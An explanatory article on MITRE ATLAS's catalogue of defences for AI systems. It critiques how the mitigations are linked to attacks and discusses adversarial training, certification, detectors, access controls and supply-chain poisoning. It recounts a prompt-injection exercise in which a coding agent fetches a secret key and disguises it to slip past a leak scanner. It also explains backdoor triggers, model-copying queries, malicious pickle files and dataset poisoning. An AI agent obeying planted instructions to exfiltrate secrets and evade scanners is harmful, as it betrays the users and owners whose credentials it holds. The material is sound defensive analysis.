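# The MITRE ATLAS mitigations: a catalogue of defences for AI systems

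## What ATLAS mitigations are and how they are linked to attacks

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems and measures against them. MITRE is an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government and maintains CVE, the standard register of known software flaws. According to a MITRE fact sheet (2023), ATLAS draws on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, which attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Security analysts and AI developers use ATLAS to identify threats to their own systems, plan tests, and report attacks in terms others will recognise.

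MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older knowledge base of attacks on ordinary computer systems, which MITRE (2026) calls "a common language for threat-informed defense". Of the 16 attacker goals in ATLAS, 14 refer to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, concern steps that only make sense when the target is a model. Version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October 2026, increased the overlap by adding prompt injection (instructions planted in text that a language model reads) and the theft of data through AI agents (models that call tools and take actions). The Japanese trade press covered both additions in 三村 (2026), *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*.

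### The vocabulary

A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing passwords. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. A case study describes one real incident or research exercise as a sequence of techniques.

In one case study, researchers attacked Claude Code Action, a coding agent that runs inside the code-hosting site GitHub. They planted a malicious prompt in the kind of GitHub content that the agent normally reads. The agent followed the prompt, used its file-reading tool to fetch a secret key, and altered the key so that GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets would not detect it. MITRE files the planted prompt under the tactic Initial Access, the theft of the key under Credential Access, and the disguise under Exfiltration. This attack was a laboratory exercise, but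 other case studies describe crimes, such as one in which two people in China used a hijacked camera feed to fool a Shanghai tax office's facial recognition and collected $77 million by fraud.

A mitigation is a security measure that ATLAS lists as countering one or more techniques. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) defines mitigations more strictly than the catalogue does, as concepts and technologies that can "prevent" a technique from succeeding.

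### One record, field by field

MITRE (2026) publishes all of ATLAS as a single text file. The July 2026 version contains 37 mitigations, all in the same format. Here is the record with the identifier AML.M0010.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Predictive AI Input Restoration |
| Description | Preprocess inputs to disrupt adversarial changes before the model evaluates them |
| Lifecycle phases | Data Preparation; AI Model Evaluation; Deployment; Monitoring and Maintenance |
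| Category | Technical - AI |
| Created | 12 April 2023 |
| Last modified | 31 July 2026 |
| References | None |
| Links to techniques | 8 |

"Predictive AI" means models that classify, detect or score rather than generate text or images. The measure targets adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong. MITRE suggests cleaning these inputs with methods such as denoising and compression. The description ends with advice to test the cleaning against adaptive adversaries, who know about the defence and design their attacks around it. This advice is the only indication in the record that the defence might fail.

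The six lifecycle phases, which run from Business and Data Understanding to Monitoring and Maintenance, show when a team needs to do the work. The category roughly indicates who should do it. Of the 37 mitigations, 17 are technical AI measures, 12 are technical cyber measures, seven are policy measures, and one, AI Red Team, belongs to all three categories. These labels need checking before anyone uses them to assign tasks. For example, adding radar alongside a camera counts as a cyber measure, and requiring a login to query a production model counts as policy, although an engineer will have to build the login.

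The empty references field is typical. Only five of the 37 entries cite anything, and several of those citations lead to product documentation. This defence comes with a warning to test it, so references to tests other people have run would have been useful.

The record for AML.M0010 also has no reference to a matching entry in ATT&CK. Only four mitigations have one: Restrict Library Loading, Encrypt Sensitive Information, Code Signing and User Training. Some of the other 33 use security measures that are decades old, such as rate limits, sandboxes and giving a program no more permissions than it needs. The enterprise part of ATT&CK has 44 mitigations, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), and a team that already works from that list will have to match most of the two catalogues by hand.

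The entry for input restoration ends with eight links to attacks. Three lead to techniques (evading a model, eroding its integrity and crafting adversarial data) and five to sub-techniques of crafting adversarial data, so they cover a narrower range of attacks than their number suggests. MITRE attaches a sentence of explanation to each link, but uses only three different sentences. One of them, that input restoration "can help remediate adversarial inputs", appears five times.

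### What a link asserts

Each link is a separate record that joins a mitigation to a technique with the word "mitigates" and includes the explanation. The July 2026 file contains 338 links. They are the most useful part of the catalogue, because a defender can start from an attack and find measures to consider. They are also easy to read too much into, because "mitigates" covers some very different relationships.

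Code signing is prevention in the ordinary sense. A developer attaches a cryptographic signature to a model file, and the computer that later loads the file checks the signature and refuses to run the file if someone has tampered with it. MITRE states in the link that the guarantee covers only manipulation "after signing took place", so a model that an attacker poisoned before its developer signed it will pass the check.

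AI Telemetry Logging means recording a deployed model's inputs and outputs, and which tools an agent used along the way. It too is linked to prompt injection. MITRE explains that logs can help identify whether anyone has submitted unsafe prompts. By then the model has already read them, so logging alone blocks nothing, but it may cut an attack short or deter an attacker who wants to stay hidden, and investigators can hardly work without it.

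AI Red Team is even further from prevention, yet it is linked to 33 techniques and sub-techniques, more than any other mitigation. For prompt injection, MITRE asks the team to plant test instructions in documents, websites, images and tool output, and then to fix any failures it finds. All of the protection comes from these fixes, so an organisation that runs the tests but fixes nothing can mark all 33 as covered without being any safer.

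Some links concern systems that the reader does not run. MITRE links Vulnerability Scanning to the publishing of poisoned models, but the registry that hosts the models must scan them before listing them. A company that downloads from the registry relies on the registry's operators to do this. For other links, MITRE explains only the attack, and the reader has to infer the defence. For example, AI Model Distribution Methods is advice to serve models from the cloud instead of shipping them on devices, but for one of its links MITRE notes only that an adversary could repackage an application with a malicious model.

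The links don't record how effective a mitigation is, how much overhead it adds, or what evidence supports it. Some of this information is in the descriptions, where MITRE warns that query limits may not stop an attack that needs few queries, and that asking a person to approve an agent's actions adds overhead.

The Claude Code Action exercise shows the trouble this can cause. MITRE links Segmentation of AI Agent Components, which includes running tools inside sandboxes, to the harvesting of credentials through an agent's tools. The agent in that exercise had some segmentation, as its shell commands could run inside a sandbox with the secrets stripped out. But the researchers exploited its file-reading tool, which worked outside the sandbox. Someone using a checklist built on MITRE's link would have marked credential harvesting as covered.

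ATT&CK has a similar weakness on the detection side. Teams often colour in a heatmap of the techniques they believe they can detect, but the colours don't show how completely a team has implemented its detections or how good they are. *Blog Posts* from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the part of MITRE that runs joint research with member companies, describe a project to add this information. ATLAS has no equivalent for its links between mitigations and attacks.

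Second-hand copies of the data can be more misleading than the original. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, hosts a late-2024 edition of MITRE's list in which every link is tagged "almost-certain", a rating that does not exist in the ATLAS file. Code signing and user training get the same tag, so it cannot be a judgement about either.

### Technique maturity rates the attack

ATLAS does have one rating, which it applies to techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced it in September of that year under the name "technique maturity" and defined three levels:

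- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** a red team exercise or similar demonstration has shown it to be effective on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

The July 2026 file, for example, rates publishing poisoned datasets as "demonstrated" and publishing poisoned models as "realized". These ratings help a team with limited time decide which threats to address first, and the ATLAS website now has a filter for this.

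But the scale measures only evidence about the attack. A mitigation linked to a realized technique may never have been used against that attack outside a laboratory, or may have failed to stop it. The case studies do not fill this gap, because mitigation records link to techniques and never to case studies. MITRE has no standard place to record that a particular mitigation stopped a particular attack.

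### How the catalogue grew

The creation dates in the file give a rough history. Nineteen entries date from April 2023, and most of them deal with adversarial examples, poisoned training data and stolen models, which were the main concerns at the time. MITRE was still calling them a "draft set" in November 2023. One more entry, on access to models in production, followed in January 2024. Six entries on generative AI and data date from March 2025, including guardrails (filters around a model), guidelines (instructions to it) and the AI bill of materials (a list of everything that went into building it). Nine more date from October and November 2025. Eight of these concern agents, and the ninth is Deepfake Detection. AI Red Team and a measure that limits the computing resources a single request can use followed in July 2026.

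The dates are not fully reliable. Colter and colleagues had already announced five of the six "March 2025" measures in September 2024, and all six appear in the edition that CIRCL hosts. The entry on model alignment has a last-modified date of 31 July 2025 but cites two papers from May and June 2026, so the year is probably a typo.

Much of the recent growth comes from Secure AI, a project that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024 so that its member companies could add to ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit the project with more than 20 case studies, more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and more than 10 mitigations, or about four times as many attack entries as defences. They thank 16 companies, including Microsoft, five banks (JPMorganChase and Lloyds among them) and several security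 firms, such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on the list, so the membership leans towards companies that deploy and defend AI systems over those that train the leading models. Outsiders can also contribute. The security company Zenity helped write the agent techniques of September 2025, and anyone can submit material through the website. MITRE now releases updates monthly, so any count of entries or links soon goes out of date.

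The number of links has grown much faster than the number of mitigations. The late-2024 edition had 26 mitigations and 104 links, an average of four each. By July 2026 the average was nine, and those 26 mitigations had 256 links. Input restoration went from three links to eight, chiefly because MITRE began to list the sub-techniques of crafting adversarial data separately. Extra links are therefore poor evidence that a defence has improved.

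MITRE also rewrote many of the older entries in the July 2026 release, narrowing six of them to predictive AI and renaming them to match.

| Entry | Name in late 2024 | Name in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| M0002 | Passive ML Output Obfuscation | Predictive AI Output Obfuscation |
| M0003 | Model Hardening | Predictive AI Model Hardening |
| M0006 | Use Ensemble Methods | Predictive AI Ensembles |
| M0009 | Use Multi-Modal Sensors | Predictive AI Multi-Sensor Fusion |
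| M0010 | Input Restoration | Predictive AI Input Restoration |
| M0015 | Adversarial Input Detection | Predictive AI Adversarial Input Detection |

The change affects anyone who planned defences from the older text. Input restoration used to apply to "all inference data", or everything a working model receives. Adversarial Input Detection used to cover any "atypical queries", including those from suspicious network addresses, so a team could reasonably have counted it as protection for a chatbot. It now covers adversarial examples sent to predictive models, and the relevant mitigation for a chatbot is Generative AI Guardrails.

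## Defences that make predictive models harder to fool

Five of those six renamed entries are meant to keep a predictive model accurate when someone feeds it adversarial examples. The sixth, output obfuscation, limits what an attacker can learn from the model's answers. In the July 2026 file, MITRE links the five to attacks 39 times, but the same eight attacks account for most of those links. The eight consist of evading a model, eroding its integrity, crafting adversarial data, and five ways of crafting it: with full access to the model, by querying it repeatedly, by building the attack on a substitute model, by hand, and by inserting a backdoor trigger.

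| Entry | Where it acts | Links | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hardening (M0003) | Model design and training | 8 | The eight above |
| Input restoration (M0010) | Between the input and the model | 8 | The eight above |
| Adversarial input detection (M0015) | Before the model, and across users' queries | 9 | The eight above, plus denial of service |
| Ensembles (M0006) | Several models side by side | 11 | The eight above, plus discovering the model's family and two supply chain attacks |
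| Multi-sensor fusion (M0009) | The physical sensors | 3 | Evasion, physical access, deepfakes |

Hardening is a doubtful defence against backdoor triggers. An attacker creates a backdoor by training the model to meet a trigger with a response the attacker has chosen. For example, an attacker could make a yellow sticker the trigger by adding photographs of stop signs with the sticker to the training data and labelling them as speed limits. The most common kind of hardening teaches a model to ignore small changes to an input. A sticker is a large change, and further training on the same poisoned labels would reinforce the backdoor.

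### Adversarial training

MITRE names four kinds of hardening: adversarial training, robust architectures, defensive distillation and certified robustness. Adversarial training has the longest record. In ordinary training, a developer looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss L as small as possible, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. In adversarial training, the developer minimises the average of the largest loss that an attacker could cause:

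min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change, and E is the average over the training data. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means the attacker may change every feature, but none by more than ε.

Nobody can find the exact maximum loss for a large neural network in reasonable time, so developers approximate it. They repeatedly nudge the input in the direction that raises the loss, trimming any change larger than ε. Then they update the model on the altered input with its correct label. With ten nudges per input, training takes roughly 11 times as much computation as usual.

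Suppose a linear model multiplies three features by three weights, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. The input is x = (0.3, 0.2, −0.1), the correct answer is "yes", and the attacker can change each feature by at most ε = 0.1. The strongest attack shifts every feature by the full 0.1 in whichever direction lowers the total, which reduces it by 0.1 times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

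| | Weights (2, −1, 1) | Weights (2, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on x | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Most the attacker can subtract | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Worst-case score | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Change per feature needed to reach zero | 0.075 | 0.3 |

With weights (2, −1, 1), the attacker flips the answer to "no" by submitting (0.2, 0.3, −0.2). No permitted change can flip it with weights (2, 0, 0), but that model is robust because it ignores two features that sometimes matter. For the unaltered input (−0.1, −0.3, 0.2), weights (2, −1, 1) give 0.3 and weights (2, 0, 0) give −0.2. If the correct answer is "yes", the robust model is wrong even without an attack.

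### How much robustness it buys, and at what price

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced adversarial training, and Madry and colleagues gave it its modern form in 2017. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Their network correctly classified about 87% of the unaltered test images and about 46% of those altered by an attacker with full knowledge of its parameters. An ordinary network misclassified almost every image under the same kind of attack.

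The best result on that test is now much higher. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened models from RobustBench. This public leaderboard measures accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% of attacked ones. It still gets about one attacked image in four wrong, including images it would misclassify without an attack.

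Papers on hardened models usually don't report how accurate an ordinary model would have been, so Bunzel looked up the accuracy of ordinary models with the same or a closely related architecture.

| Test | Hardened models | Mean accuracy, unaltered images | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean accuracy given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
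| CIFAR-10, total change up to 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, up to 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, up to 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The CIFAR-100 figure is the least certain because Bunzel had to use a related architecture for most of the models. The ten exact matches give a gap of 14 points. All 30 ImageNet comparisons use exact matches.

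Whether hardening a model is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. If an ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong and all mistakes are equally harmful, the ImageNet averages imply that hardening is worthwhile only when more than about 15% of inputs are attacks, which few systems will ever face. If a mistake that an attacker chose does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold drops to about one input in 550. On these numbers, hardening is probably not worthwhile for a photo-sorting app, but it might be for a face recognition system that guards bank accounts.

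The choice of attack also affects the score. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for several RobustBench models on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, under AutoAttack and a simpler gradient attack called PGD. One hardened model, a WideResNet-50-2, scored 48.4% under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack. A smaller model, XCiT-S12, scored 46.0% under PGD and 43.1% under AutoAttack. A buyer who compared only the PGD results would therefore pick the model that does worse under AutoAttack.

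All these figures are for attacks limited to ε, but real attackers have no reason to stay within that limit. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, which can change pixels by far more than 8 steps.

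In other domains ε has no obvious meaning. For example, some malware generates long lists of web addresses to contact its operator, and security firms train models to recognise these addresses. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey that applies ATLAS to the way companies build and run models, describes how researchers at Palo Alto Networks defeated such detectors by mutating the addresses. A team that wants to harden this kind of model must first decide which changes to allow for, and MITRE gives no guidance on that.

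### Certified robustness

A model that scores well under AutoAttack may still fail against a better attack. A certificate proves that no attack can succeed on a given input with changes up to a given size. The linear example with weights (2, 0, 0) has such a certificate for x, because the score stays positive under every allowed change.

Randomized smoothing extends the idea to large networks. The developer makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class comes up with probability p, no change with a total size below σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the limit is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. The developer estimates p from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability, and each prediction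 requires many runs of the model.

"Total size" here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values on a scale of 0 to 1. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has 150,528 values, so changing each one by 4/255 gives a total size of about 6.1. A certificate of 0.64 therefore does not cover the attack in the ImageNet row of the table above. It would cover a change of about 0.4/255 to every value, or a larger change to a few values.

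NIST notes that smoothing usually certifies only some of the test inputs. Formal verification, which mathematically proves properties of the network itself, needs too much computation for many large models and supports only certain operations. A team that relies on MITRE's phrase "certified robustness methods" should ask its supplier what share of inputs the certificate covers, and for what kind and size of change.

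### Distillation and hidden gradients

Defensive distillation does not belong in MITRE's list. A developer trains one network, softens its output probabilities by dividing the underlying scores by a "temperature" such as 100, and trains a second network to reproduce them at the same temperature. The developer then sets the temperature back to 1 before using the second network. Its scores are now so far apart that its probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1 and hardly move when the input changes. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest, but here the gradient is practically zero.

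Papernot and colleagues, who proposed distillation as a defence, reported in 2016 that it cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to under 0.5%. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner aimed their attack at the raw scores instead of the probabilities, and it succeeded against distilled networks every time. Distillation had defeated the attacks used to test the networks without making the networks harder to fool. MITRE revised the hardening entry on 31 July 2026 and kept distillation in it without a warning. Distillation is not among the three classes of defence that NIST lists as having proved resilient, which are adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification.

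In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found the same flaw in seven of nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradients that were missing, random or misleading. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Adversarial training, one of the other two defences, held up.

### Input restoration

Several of the broken defences cleaned or randomised the input before classifying it, which is what MITRE recommends under input restoration. A simple version rounds colour values. For example, a filter might divide the range from 0 to 255 into bins 32 wide and replace each value with the middle of its bin. If an attacker changes a pixel from 100 to 104, both values fall in the bin from 96 to 127, so the filter returns 112 either way and removes the attacker's change.

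But if the attacker changes a pixel from 126 to 130, the value crosses into the next bin and the filter's output jumps from 112 to 144, so a change of 4 becomes a change of 32. An attacker who knows where the boundaries are will concentrate on pixels close to them. There are seven boundaries, and a change of 4 can push the four nearest values on either side of each one across it, so 56 of the 256 possible values (22%) are usable. In a large photograph, that could mean tens of thousands of pixels.

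Rounding also obfuscates the gradient, because a tiny change to the input usually has no effect on the output. The 2018 attacks got around this with a method NIST describes as approximating the gradient on the way back through the system. The attacker runs the real filter when computing the model's answer, but ignores it when working out whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. If the filter is random, as in some of MITRE's suggestions, the attacker averages over many runs and looks for a change that still fools the model in most of them.

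MITRE explains one of the links by saying that restoration adds "an extra layer of unknowns and randomness" for an attacker who can only query the model. This may slow down someone who doesn't know about the filter. Adding a filter also takes little effort, and a team can do it even if it can't retrain the model. But the filter may remove details that the model needs, so the team has to measure accuracy on ordinary inputs again.

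### Adversarial input detection

A detector tries to recognise adversarial examples and block them before they reach the model. MITRE suggests methods such as statistical tests, auxiliary models and consistency checks. According to NIST, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten such detectors, and later work found that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a model that resists them.

A detector that reliably catches altered inputs can be turned into a robust classifier, which is surprising because detecting an altered input sounds easier than classifying it correctly. Suppose a detector accepts ordinary inputs and reliably rejects every altered input within a distance ε that the model would get wrong. If an attacker moves an input by at most ε/2, a defender can search everything within ε/2 of the altered input for a point that the detector accepts. At least one exists, namely the original.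 Any accepted point lies within ε of the original, so the model must classify it correctly. The detector, combined with this search and the model, is therefore a robust classifier for changes up to ε/2. The search may be far too slow to use, but anyone who claims a near-perfect detector is also claiming, in principle, to have solved a problem on which the best CIFAR-10 model still fails a quarter of the time.

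False alarms are a problem too. Suppose 100 of a million inputs are attacks, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of legitimate inputs. It flags 95 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate inputs, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. A company can accept that if an alarm only triggers a second check, but probably not if it locks a customer out.

The more promising part of MITRE's entry is monitoring for suspicious patterns of queries. An attacker without access to the model's parameters can submit many slightly different versions of an input and watch how the answers change. NIST reports that recent attacks of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is few enough to stay under a generous query limit, but submitting so many variants of one input is still unusual for a normal user. Monitoring query patterns does not stop an attacker who builds the example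 on a substitute model and submits it once. MITRE still links detection to these transfer attacks, on the grounds that a detector can block the malicious input when it arrives.

### Ensembles and extra sensors

An ensemble is a group of models that perform the same task, with a rule for combining their outputs. MITRE asks for models that differ in architecture, training or features, and for a rule that stops one fooled model from controlling the result. A plain average doesn't meet that requirement. If three models give scores of 2, 1 and 2 and an attacker drives one of the 2s down to −10, the average falls to −2.3 and the prediction flips. The median falls only to 1, so the prediction stays the same.

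Even with a good rule for combining the models' outputs, the benefit is modest. Suppose an attack fools each of three models 30% of the time and a majority vote decides the output. If the models fail independently, the attack fools the majority 21.6% of the time. If they always fail together, the figure stays at 30%. If the attack instead fools each model 60% of the time, independence raises the majority's failure rate to 64.8%.

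The models in an ensemble are also unlikely to fail independently. Adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, and NIST cites research suggesting that different models learn overlapping decision boundaries. An attacker with full access doesn't need to rely on transfer and can optimise against all the models at once. MITRE justifies the two supply chain links by saying that several models ensure "minimal performance loss" if one has a flaw. That claim is therefore too strong. It is reasonable when the flaw affects one component and the others come from different suppliers, but three models fine-tuned from the same flawed download would share the flaw.

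Multi-sensor fusion applies the same reasoning to hardware, where independence is easier to achieve. A pattern printed on a sign may fool a camera, but lidar measures distance with laser pulses and does not depend on the sign's colours in the same way. The designer still needs a rule for combining the readings that no single sensor can dominate, and has to choose the sensors early because the training data must include their readings. MITRE therefore places this work in the first three lifecycle phases, before deployment.

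Identity checks show where extra sensors help. NIST says the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the last half of 2020, by people using masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of someone else. A depth camera can tell a flat screen from a head. According to prosecutors, a man in New Jersey wore wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me in a $2.5 million fraud. A depth camera would be less useful against him, because a man in a wig still has a three-dimensional face. In the Shanghai tax case, the criminals hijacked the camera feed, so a second sensor would have helped only if they could not also forge its data.

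### Testing against someone who knows the defence

MITRE advises teams to test against adaptive adversaries, but only in the entry for input restoration. The advice applies at least as much to detectors, ensembles and any hardening method that lacks a certificate. In an adaptive test, the testers get the full design and attack the system as a whole, including its filters and detectors. They work around any step that blocks the gradient and look for inputs that both fool the model and pass the detector. They should also try very large changes to the input. If accuracy stays high even when the attacker may alter an image beyond recognition, the attack is broken and the result is not evidence that the defence works.

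Teams should be wary of being the only ones to run this test on their own defences. NIST reports that Tramèr and colleagues designed adaptive attacks against 13 published defences and got past all of them. Several of the designers had already tried adaptive tests on their own defences. A designer who believes in a defence may stop at the first attack that fails, so it is better to give the test to someone who gains from breaking the defence.

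NIST is revising its guidance. The draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published on 9 November, updates the taxonomy of attacks and mitigations and is open for comment until 18 December. NIST (2026) says in its announcement that the draft now focuses on attacks on agentic systems and introduces a separate index for them. For predictive models, the March 2025 edition remains NIST's latest final version, and it describes designing a model that resists evasion and stays accurate as a problem that is still open.

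Vassilev, who also worked on that edition, said more bluntly in Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) that attacks were more numerous and powerful than the available mitigations. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which it says supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. For the five entries here, that would mean repeating the adaptive tests whenever the model changes or someone publishes a stronger attack.

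## Controls on access, supply chains, generative AI and agents

Most of the other entries in the catalogue restrict who can access a model, which files and data go into it, what it reads and writes, and what an agent can do with its tools, rather than making the model more robust.

### Access to models

To protect models at rest in a company's internal storage, MITRE recommends giving only approved staff access to model registries and training data (M0005). For models in production, which answer queries from users or other software, it recommends requiring a login and monitoring the queries (M0019).

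In 2023 the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private container registries open to the internet. These registries store software packaged with everything it needs to run, and the packages contained 1,453 different AI models. About 70% of the registries let outsiders upload files. An attacker could have replaced a company's model with an altered one of the same name, and the company's automated systems might then have deployed it. Basic access control would have prevented this.

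Login checks do little to stop an attacker who has valid credentials. In 2024 the security company Sysdig found criminals using stolen cloud credentials to run language models at their victims' expense. The criminals had set up a service to resell the access, and Sysdig estimated that abuse of a single model could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day. To catch the abuse, the victims needed query monitoring or a spending cap.

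Ray, a framework for spreading AI workloads over many machines, has no login, and attackers exploited exposed Ray clusters for at least seven months. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, calls the missing login a design decision and disputes that it is a vulnerability. Static scans therefore don't report it, so a company that relied on vulnerability scanning would have had no warning. Attackers still look for exposed AI systems. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes intruders who stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency on such systems. One target was LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to models from many providers and so tends to hold keys for all of them.

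Output obfuscation (M0002) reduces what each answer reveals. Suppose a linear model with three weights and a constant b turns its total z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An attacker who sees the exact p can calculate z = ln(p/(1 − p)). The input (0, 0, 0) reveals b, and (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) each reveal one weight plus b, so four queries are enough to copy the model. If the service answers only "yes" or "no", the attacker can learn the boundary between the two answers, which takes three numbers to describe. Each answer reveals at most one bit, so finding those numbers to ten binary digits each takes at least 30 queries.

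Obfuscation therefore slows copying but does not stop it, and legitimate users lose the confidence scores too. It also helps little when the output is the product, as in translation. Researchers at UC Berkeley queried public translation services and built a copy of nearly the same quality. They then used the copy to design inputs that made Google Translate and Systran drop sentences or produce vulgar translations.

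Query limits (M0004) slow attempts to copy a model. An attack that needs N queries takes N/(r × k) days if the attacker has k accounts and each can send r queries a day. At 1,000 queries a day per account, an attack that needs a million queries takes 1,000 days from one account but only 10 days from 100 accounts. How much the limit slows an attacker therefore depends on the checks on opening an account. MITRE warns about requests spread over many accounts and about stolen credentials, and suggests also setting limits by device or by customer organisation.

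Query limits don't apply to a model on the attacker's own computer, so MITRE also advises companies to publish less about their systems (M0000) and to withhold models and datasets (M0001). These measures may only delay attackers. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, but researchers at Brown University reproduced it from what OpenAI had already published.

Resource limits (M0036) cover the opposite case, in which an attacker sends few requests but makes each one use a lot of resources. Suppose an agent can split a task into five subtasks, and each subtask into five more, down to four levels. One request can then create 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 subtasks. With a cap of two levels, the maximum is 30. MITRE also suggests caps on running time, memory, output length, tool calls and spending. Caps that are too tight will cut off legitimate work, so the team needs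 to know the size of its normal jobs.

### Supply chains and training data

Most companies build their AI systems partly from models, software packages and datasets they download, and an attacker can tamper with any of these. Seven entries in the catalogue address this risk.

| Control | What a team can learn from it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checksums (M0014) | Whether a file has changed since someone recorded its checksum | Harm already in the original |
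| Code signing (M0013) | Who signed a file, and whether it has changed since | Tampering before the signature |
| Vulnerability scanning (M0016) | Whether a file contains known kinds of dangerous code | New disguises, and faults in the model's behaviour |
| Model validation (M0008) | How the model behaves in tests | Behaviour that nobody tests |
| AI bill of materials (M0023) | Which components a system contains | Whether they are safe |
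| Dataset provenance (M0025) | Where data came from and who changed it | Poison from a trusted source |
| Sanitizing training data (M0007) | Which records look suspicious | Poison that looks ordinary |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. In practice, any change to the file produces a different code. The team has to get the expected code from somewhere the attacker can't edit, because otherwise the attacker could replace both the file and the code.

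In 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. The attackers had stored them as pickle files, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data. A computer runs these instructions in order as it loads the file. The malicious ones came first and gave the attackers remote control of the computer before loading failed at a damaged part of the file. Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, relied on reading files to the end, so it flagged neither model.

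A scanner that copes with damaged files would have helped, and MITRE now asks for one in the scanning entry. Hugging Face has changed Picklescan to catch this trick, although other malicious pickle files may still get past it. Checksums would not have helped, because users received exactly the file that the attackers had uploaded. Signing would have protected a company that loads models only from publishers it trusts. Refusing pickle files and using a format such as safetensors, which cannot contain executable instructions, would be safer still, but none of the 37 entries recommends this. MITRE lists corrupting a model to evade a scanner as a separate technique, but links no mitigation to it.

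A bill of materials, which records the software in each system, is most useful after an attack. Between 25 and 30 December 2022, people who installed the pre-release Linux version of PyTorch, a popular AI framework, could receive a malicious package with the same name as one of its components. A company with a bill of materials could have found the affected machines quickly, but it would have needed a checksum of the genuine component to block the package.

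Some harmful models contain no malicious code. Researchers at Mithril Security edited an open language model so that it stated one false fact, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. A scanner that looks for malicious code would find nothing in such a model, so a team has to rely on validation. But random tests are unlikely to expose a rare fault. If one input in a million triggers the fault, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of including such an input.

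Datasets can also change after their publishers have checked them. Many image datasets are lists of web links with captions, because the images would take up too much storage or raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who trains a model on the dataset has to download the images, sometimes years later. By then some domain names have expired, and a new owner can put different images at the same addresses.

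In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images. Earlier research had found that this share is often enough to poison a model. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they studied. The researchers bought some of the domains that hosted the images and, without poisoning anything, recorded the requests, which confirmed that people were still downloading the data.

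Checksums would have prevented this attack. The publisher records one for each image at collection, and anyone who downloads the dataset discards images that no longer match. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after the researchers contacted their maintainers. However, the checks also reject images that a website has merely resized or recompressed.

MITRE describes this attack in six steps but does not link checksums to any of the techniques involved. Someone who looks up data poisoning will find sanitizing and provenance instead. Provenance records would help if they included checksums. Sanitizing is a poor substitute at this scale, since a filter that wrongly removes 1% of good images would discard about 4 million of them to catch 40,000 poisoned ones.

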